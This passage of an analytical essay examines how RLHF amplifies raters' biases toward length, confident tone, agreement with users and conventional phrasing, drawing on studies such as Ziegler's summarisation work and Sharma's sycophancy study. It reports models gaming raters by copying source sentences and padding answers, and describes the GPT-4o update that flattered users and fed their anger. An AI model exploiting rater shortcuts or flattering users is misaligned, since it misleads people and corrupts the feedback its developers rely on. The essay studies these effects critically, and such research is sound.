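Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters pick the more confident of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices will score the confident answer 0.2 points higher. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e², or about 7. A model that wrote confident answers half the time before training will write them 88% of the time afterward. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the example shows how training can greatly amplify a slight preference in the ratings.

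### Summaries that copied the source

OpenAI met this problem three years before InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues used RLHF to tune a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to summarise Reddit posts and news stories. Raters from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers collected 60,000 such choices for each task. They kept retraining the reward model during the process, so the raters were increasingly judging the tuned model's own work. For the final test, three raters compared two summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. The tuned model won this often:

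| Opponent | Reddit posts | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96% | 91% |
| SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A small language model beat human writers 96% of the time, a result Ziegler and colleagues call worrisome. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. It still lost to a program that only copies the opening.

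An advantage of copying is that copied sentences usually stay true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found that 26 of the tuned model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each for the base model. By the fault-rate formula, if raters cared only about accuracy, the tuned model would win 88% of news comparisons with the base model, close to the actual 91%. Thirty summaries is a small sample, but accuracy could plausibly explain most of that result.

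It is a poor explanation for the victory over human writers, whose summaries can't have been wrong nearly that often. The researchers had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but hadn't mentioned copying. They suspect that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. A rater who does this will prefer a clumsy extract to a good paraphrase. The raters and researchers also differed somewhat on what made a good summary. The two groups picked the same Reddit summary out of four only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 60% of the time.

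Ziegler and colleagues say it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. A high win rate with those raters shows that the model has learned what they reward, which may not be what the developers wanted, and training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they work. OpenAI later had new raters evaluate InstructGPT, but this solves only part of the problem, because new raters working at the same pace could easily take the same shortcuts.

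### Length

People who compared answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering system, only slightly favoured the longer ones. Always choosing the longer answer would match their choices 55.7% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on these comparisons and found that its scores favoured length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

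The researchers then used this reward model to tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone SFT. Its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and its average score rose by 0.82 points. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after, the score rose by only 0.02 points, so on this dataset RLHF had raised the score almost entirely by making the answers longer.

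Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to how the reward model learned. On most pairs of answers, it never became confident about which one people preferred. When it did become confident, it was mostly relying on length, including on pairs it got wrong. Length dominated because it was easier to learn than the other reasons for people's choices.

Singhal and colleagues also dropped the reward model and rewarded the language model only for approaching a target length. This version had a win rate of 56% against the SFT model, compared with 58% for the version tuned in the normal way. The small gap reflects badly on the reward model, but two things complicate the comparison. The judges were language models used in place of people, and they may favor long answers themselves. The length reward also did more than add words. Its answers averaged 118 tokens, yet they did better than the longest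 of eight answers from the SFT model, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting ruled out padding by repetition, so the model could most easily write more by being more descriptive. If so, raters had good reason to prefer some of the extra length.

Better data can sometimes break the link. The researchers removed comparisons from a dataset of technical questions from Stack Exchange until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred it to the normally tuned one 57% of the time. This didn't work on the other two datasets.

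The human raters in Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's study also gave higher scores to longer answers, but only until the answers became repetitive.

### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave five tuned models the same kinds of request, such as summarising an article or explaining how to do something, and added a hidden instruction to be authoritative or to be cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the outputs, a second looked for specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the outputs were. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of outputs that each group marked as containing a factual error:

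| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in answers written with no hidden instruction, and less than a tenth as often in the authoritative ones. The researchers had asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so either many of them didn't or the tone persuaded them anyway. The cautious answers were more accurate, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues admit that their checks aren't a strictly unbiased standard, but only a very large bias could reverse this pattern.

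Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality scores, at 0.68. This doesn't prove that raters reward a confident tone, because good answers may sound more confident. Another test in the same study shows that a general impression affects specific judgements. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it, although the mismatch didn't make its facts any less true. General impressions could have influenced OpenAI's yes-or-no labels for InstructGPT in the same way.

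InstructGPT instead hedged too much, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect came partly from their instruction to reward humility. Hosking and colleagues had let their quality raters use any criteria they thought important. The two results are consistent if training strengthens whatever raters take as a sign of quality. People who choose their own criteria seem to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, while raters following OpenAI's instructions may have taken "it depends" as a sign of honesty. But this is only a suspicion, because OpenAI didn't try other instructions.

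### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people's choices in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons rewarded this behavior. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

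Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points with the others held equal. So these raters modestly rewarded agreement, and they also rewarded qualities that can conflict with it, such as truthfulness.

The same researchers also tested whether people can resist a convincing falsehood. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and had crowdworkers choose between a response that explained the mistake and one that endorsed it. The crowdworkers usually chose the truth, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers had picked each false response from 4,096 attempts by its reward model score, and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything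 up. The crowdworkers didn't believe the misconceptions themselves, so the test measured how easily an argument fools people, but not how much they like being told they are right.

Ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning, which suggests that pretraining and SFT also contribute. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy, while picking the best of several responses with the same reward model reduced others.

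#### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of the company's first statement, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials had rated it well.

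The feedback came from ordinary users rating their own conversations. They knew what they had wanted from ChatGPT, while OpenAI's paid raters had to guess, but they were also the ones being flattered. The case suggests that people can approve of a response in the moment and object to the model's behaviour once they have seen more of it, though the people who complained may not have been the ones who pressed thumbs-up. It is also hard to tell how strongly users preferred the sycophantic version, because these accounts give no win rates.

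#### When agreement is right

An agreeable response is often the correct one, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore had a language model grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test set, the model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

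In three collections of human choices, the more agreeable response had a win rate of 55% in Anthropic's data, 54% in votes from Chatbot Arena, and 51% in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. These figures count ties in agreeableness as half a win. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

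The collections differed most where the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in Anthropic's data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the raters' roles could explain this, since an arena visitor picks a personal favourite, while Community Alignment may encourage a more considered judgement. The prompts and models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters' role.

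### People compared with reward models

In ordinary data, answers that differ in length or agreeableness usually differ in other ways too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate such features by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of plain and exaggerated answers. Four reward models and three language models also compared the answers.

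People mostly weren't swayed by the five features. On average, the correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, a slight dislike, compared with +0.36 for the reward model. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while the language-model judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The main exception was lists, which people liked nearly as much as the reward models did.

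The reward models' biases may have come from small imbalances in their training data. When only one of two answers in that data used jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, it had won 65.5% of the time. The preference for answers with jargon could easily have come from something that often accompanies it, such as expertise, but the reward models learned to reward jargon itself, much as Singhal and colleagues' reward model had done with length.

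This makes the human raters look better than the models trained on their choices, but Bharadwaj and colleagues caution that rewriting made the features conspicuous. One of their sycophantic samples describes a user's question about the benefits of exercise as "insightful". Most readers would notice that, but they might well miss the subtler sycophancy that a trained model learns to write. The raters also had to justify each choice in writing, which probably slowed them down.

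### InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3

Of these studies, only Ziegler and colleagues' had people compare a tuned model directly with its base model. The others mostly compare tuned outputs with each other, so they bear more directly on how reward models are trained, and on results like InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model, than on its 85% win rate against GPT-3. If the tuned model writes a story and the base model produces a list of writing exercises, a rater can choose between them without relying on length, confidence or agreement.

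For a rough estimate of how much these features could matter, suppose InstructGPT's output was longer, more confident and more agreeable than GPT-3's on every prompt. Suppose also that each advantage alone would raise its win rate from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature. In the reward model's formula, each advantage then adds 0.24 points, and all three add 0.72, which gives a win rate of 67%. That is far below InstructGPT's 85% against GPT-3 but close to its 71% against prompted GPT-3.

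The estimate is too high in one respect, because a request for a story about a bear and a seal gives a model no opinion to agree with, and InstructGPT tended to hedge. It could also be too low, because a tuned output and a base output may differ in length far more than two tuned outputs do, and nobody has measured how raters respond to such large gaps between tuned and base outputs. So surface features probably can't explain why raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 without a prefix, but they could explain a good part of its lead once GPT-3 had a prefix that got it to attempt the task.

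OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty with ratings it already has by checking how often the longer output won and whether InstructGPT's lead over prompted GPT-3 shrinks among pairs of similar length. The company hasn't released the data, so outside researchers would need a new experiment. They could take a current base model and its tuned version, keep only the prompts where both attempt the task, and have editors rewrite some outputs to match in length and tone without changing their claims. Half the raters would work at the usual pace, and the other half would have plenty of time and a reliable source to check against. If the tuned model's lead shrank after the rewriting, raters had been rewarding length or tone. If it shrank only for the raters with more time, those working at the usual pace had been missing errors that the tuned model's style made harder to notice.

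## Conventionality

Two answers can match in length, tone and accuracy and still differ in how expected they are. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, illustrate this with two jokes about coffee. In the familiar one, the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The other says that cold brew is coffee that took a gap year to find itself. They hypothesize that raters tend to prefer the familiar kind of joke even when the other is just as good, and call this tendency typicality bias.

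The hypothesis comes from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, to judge statements that are easy to read as truer and better, and to accept information with less scrutiny when it fits their existing ideas.

### Measuring how expected a text is

The usual measure of conventionality is a text's average log-probability under a base model. A program gives the model the prompt and then the text, one token at a time, and records the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. It then averages the logarithms of the n probabilities:

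average log-probability = (1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

The result is always zero or less, and more predictable text scores closer to zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An average of −2 nats means a typical token had a probability of about 14%, and an average of −1.5 means about 22%. A base model is suited to measuring predictability because it was trained on a huge range of ordinary writing.

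Dividing by n separates conventionality from length. Without it, a 50-token answer at −2 nats per token would score −100 and a 200-token answer −400, although both are equally predictable per token. Length can still distort the average. When *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) scored stories without their prompts, the first few tokens had very low probabilities because nothing yet indicated the subject, and short stories had few later tokens to offset them. The one-word story "Silence" scored −6.2 nats. Putting the writing prompt before each story solved the problem.

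Conventionality also differs from coherence. The explanation of autumn leaves that compared their green to a tablecloth is coherent but unexpected, while a paragraph that repeats one sentence ten times is predictable but bad. In practice the two overlap, because muddled text usually contains improbable words. Raters who prefer probable text may therefore be rewarding coherence.

### The size of the bias

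Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested their hypothesis on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They calculated each answer's average log-probability under two base models and fitted the reward-model formula, assuming that one answer's lead in points was a constant α times its lead in average log-probability. If raters didn't care how probable an answer was, α would be about 0. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07.

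In these pairs, an answer one standard deviation more probable than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating, a win rate of 59% or 60%. *Verbalized Sampling* reports this as an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, because it compares an answer one standard deviation less probable than its rival with one that is one standard deviation more probable. The preference is modest, but at least as large as the biggest effects Sharma and colleagues found for single features such as agreement with the user.

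A second analysis used 28,283 pairs and controlled statistically for differences in correctness instead of excluding them. It gave a similar estimate, with α at 0.46 or 0.49.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If one is clumsy, unfinished or hard to follow, that would lower both its probability and its helpfulness rating. Nik Khah and Bahreini had trouble separating predictability from quality when they tried to create pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but some no longer made sense. In one, a river that hasn't existed for centuries appears on a map, but a paragraph later it must have been erased. The two researchers read eight pairs, some made this way and some from ordinary samples, without knowing which story was which. Three of the eight less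 predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs, and more creative in six. Eight pairs is very few, and they had picked four of them as extreme cases, but the exercise shows how a rater could favour predictable stories simply because more of them are coherent.

Another test in *Verbalized Sampling* is weaker evidence. The researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference collections and checked how often five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. The test didn't match answers for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been better as well as more probable. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the four collections, so that collection isn't evidence about human raters.

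### How training could magnify it

As with a confident tone, training can magnify a slight bias in the ratings. Let p be the base model's probability for a whole answer, and q the value that raters put on everything else about it. *Verbalized Sampling* writes the raters' score as:

score = q + α log p

By the formula from Ziegler and colleagues, ideal RLHF multiplies p by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. Since e^((α/β) log p) is the same as p^(α/β), the result is:

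tuned probability ∝ p × p^(α/β) × e^(q/β) = p^(1 + α/β) × e^(q/β)

Equally good answers have the same q, so it cancels, and the tuned model's probabilities for them are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose α is twice β, so the power is 3, and the base model gives one joke a probability of 60% and an equally good one 40%. Their cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, so after training the first joke has a probability of 77% and the second 23%. Repeating the process would widen the gap again. But two jokes that start at 50% each stay at 50%, because the bias only amplifies existing differences in probability.

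A small difference in quality can cancel the effect. If β is 0.1 in this example and α is therefore 0.2, the less likely joke draws level once raters value it 0.12 points more. On quality alone, a joke with a 0.12-point lead would win only 53% of comparisons. Typicality bias should therefore matter most for jokes, stories and other requests with many answers of similar quality, and least for questions with one right answer.

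The estimates of α can't be used directly in this derivation, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, and the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is n times larger for an answer of n tokens. If all the answers have n tokens, the power should be 1 + α/(nβ). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the published formula gives a power of 6.7, but the corrected power is about 1.38 for a 15-token joke and 1.057 for a 100-token answer. Even a power this close to 1 can matter for long answers, because their probabilities usually differ by far more than 60 to 40. If one 100-token answer is more probable than another by 0.2 nats per token, the bias multiplies its odds by about 3. The measured bias is therefore strong enough to push a model towards predictable answers, but it doesn't show that training would reduce a large set of good long answers to a single one.

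The derivation also assumes that RLHF starts from the base model. OpenAI started InstructGPT's RLHF from an SFT model, which may already have had a narrower or wider range of answers than the base model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Skobelev, Fithian and Han show that SFT can narrow or widen that range, depending on the model and the data. They also note that a perfect reward model could preserve typicality bias, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

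### Why raters still reject base models' outputs

Even if raters like text that is probable under a base model, they had reason to dislike what GPT-3 wrote. A likely continuation of a prompt, such as another writing exercise, may not answer it. The HelpSteer test compared answers of equal correctness, so it isn't evidence that raters would choose a probable response that doesn't answer the prompt over a less probable one that does.

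The other reason is that random samples from a base model aren't the text to which it assigns the highest probability. Even if unlikely tokens are rare, a long answer sampled at a temperature of 1 will probably contain several, and some of them will lead to strange text.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how sampling settings affect human ratings of a model's text. They had a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters continue 48 text openings under 20 sampling settings, and collected more than 38,000 paired ratings from 146 crowdworkers. Sampling directly from the model's probabilities gave the most varied text and the lowest quality. They attribute this to the model's training, which ensures that good text gets a high probability but not that all high-probability text is good.

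More probable text got better ratings only up to a point. The researchers had crowdworkers rate 100 continuations, each 30 tokens long, across a wide range of probabilities. Quality rose with probability, peaked at a total log-probability of about −58, or about 14% per token, and then fell. Their sample continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu show why:

| Continuation | Total log-probability | Typical probability per token |
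|---|---|---|
| A string of names and broken words | −229 | 0.05% |
| A sensible remark about leaving a message or calling | −86 | 6% |
| The opening sentence again, almost word for word | −23 | 46% |

Only about 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the peak, although for some prompts the share may have been close to half. Most base-model samples are therefore on the side of the curve where more predictable text gets better ratings. This fits the result from HelpSteer. The statistical model used there couldn't have detected a peak, because it requires the preference to have the same direction at every level of probability.

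Probability doesn't fully explain quality even below the peak. The researchers paired outputs sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with outputs sampled at 1 that had the same total log-probability. Crowdworkers clearly preferred those sampled at 0.7, possibly because a run of fairly likely words reads better than an equally probable text in which nearly every word is obvious and one is bizarre. A method designed to favour probable whole sentences did worse than all the methods that favour probable tokens one at a time.

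These results come from short continuations by an old, small model, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20). But the task had no instruction to follow, so the results show that raters can prefer fairly predictable text for reasons unrelated to following instructions.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, are among the few to ask people to compare a base model's creative writing with that of its tuned versions. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions, Meta's Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full (a version of Tülu 3). Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones, and the researchers kept only outputs with the right number of lines.

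For each topic they entered five poems per model into three separate contests, one for originality, one for pleasantness and one for overall preference. That made 12 contests of 15 poems. People on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, made 60 pairwise comparisons in each contest, or 720 in total. The winning poems came from these models:

| Contest | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu-Full |
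|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Across the contests, a poem's preference rank had an average correlation of 0.34 with its pleasantness rank and −0.08 with its originality rank. Raters could tell that the base model's poems were original but didn't like them more for it.

With only four topics, some of these results could easily be luck. If the three models had equal chances, the base model would win all four originality contests about once in 81 attempts, but it would lose all four pleasantness contests about one time in five. Its single win for preference is also close to the 1.3 expected by chance. Its poems did worse overall than that win suggests, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. Each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average, so the ranks are rough, and a correlation of −0.08 is indistinguishable from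 zero.

The most original of the coffee poems, by the base model, is about adenosine, receptors and neurotransmitters going insane. It is vivid but awkward, and its grammar is hard to follow. Tulu-Full's poem describes a rich aroma at dawn and calls coffee "a soothing friend". A reader could prefer the second because it is familiar or because it is better made. The contests show that raters put little value on originality, but West and Potts didn't report how probable the poems were under a base model, so we can't tell whether raters liked the winning poems for being conventional or for being competent.

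### General readers and trained readers

A preference for easy poems may depend on how much poetry a reader knows. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Porter and Machery compared poems by famous poets with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5, a tuned model. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the poets included Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and each of the 1,634 participants read five real poems by one poet and five imitations of that poet.

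Participants were more likely to think that a person had written the imitations. In a second experiment, described in a press release from Nature Asia, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who were told nothing about authorship rated the imitations higher overall. Those who were told that a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whoever had written it. OpenAI's raters knew that both outputs in each comparison came from models, so this knowledge shouldn't have favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3.

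Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts preferred the imitations because simpler poems are easier to understand, and that they mistook the complexity of the real poems for machine incoherence. A reader who makes this mistake penalises a text for being unexpected while believing it is muddled. Some of the difficulty, though, must come from centuries-old English, which would put people off for reasons unrelated to originality. The computer scientist Ernest Davis did not share the participants' taste, and replied with an essay titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

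Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared trained and general readers directly. Their 10,920 judgements of paired excerpts, one by a person and one by an AI model, came from 28 readers with training from a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programme and 516 other readers with a college education. For models that had only instructions and examples in the prompt to work from, the results were:

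| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for AI on writing quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Odds ratio for AI on fidelity to a style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Agreement on writing quality (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement on fidelity to a style (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.10 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured AI over the human writers, and one below 1 means the reverse. The trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for both quality and style. The general readers preferred the AI excerpts for quality but had no significant preference on style. The result doesn't apply to all AI writing, since, according to the paper's title, readers preferred the outputs of models trained on books to those of expert writers.

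The general readers' low agreement makes their preference hard to interpret. If they chose AI and human excerpts equally often, a kappa of 0.08 would mean that two of them picked the same excerpt about 54% of the time, compared with about 70% for two trained readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote depends heavily on who was sampled. It recommends reporting the different kinds of taste among raters instead of one win rate.

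OpenAI's raters resembled the general readers more closely. Most had a degree, and OpenAI had selected them for sensitivity to harmful text and agreement with its researchers, not for literary training. Ratings from trained writers might have produced a reward model that gave higher scores to a different kind of story, though those writers would probably still have preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 didn't attempt the task.

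### Predictable stories

Tuned models do seem to write more predictably, though perhaps not because of raters' preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of tuning. After SFT, both families had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. OLMo-2 then had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At every stage, each model wrote 20 short stories for each of ten prompts. The other family's base model then scored how surprising the stories were, where surprise is the average log-probability with the minus sign removed:

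| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 nats per token | 2.105 nats per token |
| SFT | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
| DPO | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| Final stage | 7.7% lower | same as DPO |

The whole drop came during SFT, which trained the models to imitate example answers and used no preferences between answers. DPO, which did use preferences, made the stories very slightly more surprising to the outside model. So in these two families, typicality bias in preference data can't be the main reason the stories became more predictable to that model.

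DPO did keep moving the stories towards the tuned model's own style. The researchers also measured this, by comparing each story's surprise under its own family's fully tuned model with its surprise under that family's base model. Part of that style is common to chatbots in general, since the other family's tuned model gave similar results for the same stories, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* likewise found that models from several companies tended to shift human texts in the same directions when continuing them, for instance from a conversational, involved style to a more informational one. Preference training may therefore make a model's writing more typical of chatbots without making it more typical of writing in general.

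These measurements allow a rough estimate of how much conventionality could have contributed to InstructGPT's lead. The tuned stories were 0.13 to 0.52 nats per token less surprising. At the values of α estimated from HelpSteer, differences of that size correspond to 0.08 to 0.34 points and a win rate of 52% to 58%, which is far below 85% and also below 71%. The estimate applies measurements from one set of models and raters to another, so it could be very inaccurate. It may also be too high, because OpenAI's published GPT-3 samples used a lower temperature than its InstructGPT samples, and lower temperatures make text more predictable.

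### AI judges

Tuning may make a model favour predictable writing when it judges as well as when it writes, which matters because developers often use language models in place of human raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with the same models. They showed each model 200 pairs of stories by the other model family and recorded the probability it gave to "A" or "B" as the better response. This works even for a base model, because it only has to predict the next token. They presented every pair in both orders and adjusted for length.

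Tuning hardly changed the models' choices. By the best estimates, no tuned model's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point over its base model's. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, and the preference could have grown by about five points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's judges slightly favoured the more predictable story at every stage, including the base model, while Zephyr's slightly favoured the less predictable one.

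The wording of the question mattered much more. When asked for the "more creative" story, none of the tuned models reliably preferred a story to a copy with its words in random order. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. Both base models reliably preferred the original, and so did every model when asked for the "better" story.

These results don't settle what people prefer, because the main study had no human ratings. A model's choice between "A" and "B" reflects its training, and AI judges are known to differ from people on style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without markdown, the marks that produce headings and lists. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*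 reports that AI judges were strongly biased towards text from models that reason before answering, and suggests that one possible cause is sensitivity to surface features such as sentence length.

So people could have a typicality bias that AI judges lack, or the reverse. To test for this bias in people, researchers would need pairs of stories that are equally coherent but differ in how predictable they are. Nik Khah and Bahreini think this would require a stronger model than the one they used, or human-written stories that people have already rated for quality.

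## What the ratings say about narrower outputs

If most readers like fairly predictable text, a model that gives similar answers again and again might simply be a better model. On this view, the variety that tuning removes consists mostly of answers nobody wanted. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters preferred tuned models' outputs to base models' outputs.
2. Their preferences tracked quality.
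3. Tuned models produce a narrower range of outputs than base models.
4. The narrowing is what raised the ratings.

If all four are true, instruction tuning narrows the range of outputs by removing bad ones.

### Preferences and quality

Raters' preference for tuned outputs is well established for the models of 2022. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time. The evidence is limited because there is no similar comparison for current base models.

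The best reason to think that these preferences reflected quality is that GPT-3 had real faults, such as ignoring the request or inventing quotations. But such faults can't explain most of InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model. Raters could have preferred InstructGPT's answers for their length, confidence or familiar phrasing, even if those qualities made the answers no better.

With open-ended requests, it isn't clear that there is a single quality for ratings to track. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended requests that people had typed to a chatbot. They had 25 people rate each response from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare the responses in each of 500 pairs. The raters often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across all the options. OpenAI mostly collected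 one judgement per comparison, so it would have recorded an even split like this as a preference for whichever output its one rater liked.

Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models handle such cases badly because they give different scores to answers that people like equally on average. They found that the scores of six leading reward models matched people's average ratings less well among answers of similar quality and among answers that divided the raters. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because chance accounts for more of the difference between average ratings when answers barely differ in quality. Even an excellent scorer would match those averages less closely.

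Differences in taste can still narrow a model's outputs without improving them. Suppose 60% of readers prefer comic stories about a frog, 40% prefer sad ones, and the two kinds are equally well written. A reward model that fits these choices will score comic stories about 0.41 points higher. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of a comic story by about 58. A model that wrote comic stories half the time before RLHF will now write them 98% of the time.

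This raises the ratings, since about 60% of readers now get the kind of story they prefer, up from 50%. But training has removed good stories, which hurts readers on average when they ask for two. The chance of getting at least one story of the preferred kind falls from 75% for every reader with the old model to an average of about 61% across all readers with the new one.

### How much narrower tuned models are

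Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how much RLHF narrows a model's outputs. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They then compared a version that had only SFT with one that also had RLHF, sampling 16 summaries per version for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

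They measured how varied the summaries' word sequences were, how far apart the summaries were in meaning, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but about the same on the third measure. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that RLHF had pushed it somewhat towards a single style.

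These results compare the RLHF model with the SFT model, so they don't show that the RLHF model was narrower than the base model. In early experiments on following instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect that their measures work poorly on longer outputs, so narrowing could have occurred in those experiments too, but they didn't demonstrate it.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models directly with tuned ones from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The models wrote stories for 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged how much pairs of stories overlapped in concept and theme. The tuned models' stories were far more alike, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of −3.60, where 0.8 counts as large. Yet their wording was more varied than the base models' (+1.65), so a comparison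 of word sequences alone would have suggested that tuning made the stories more diverse.

#### The comparison with people

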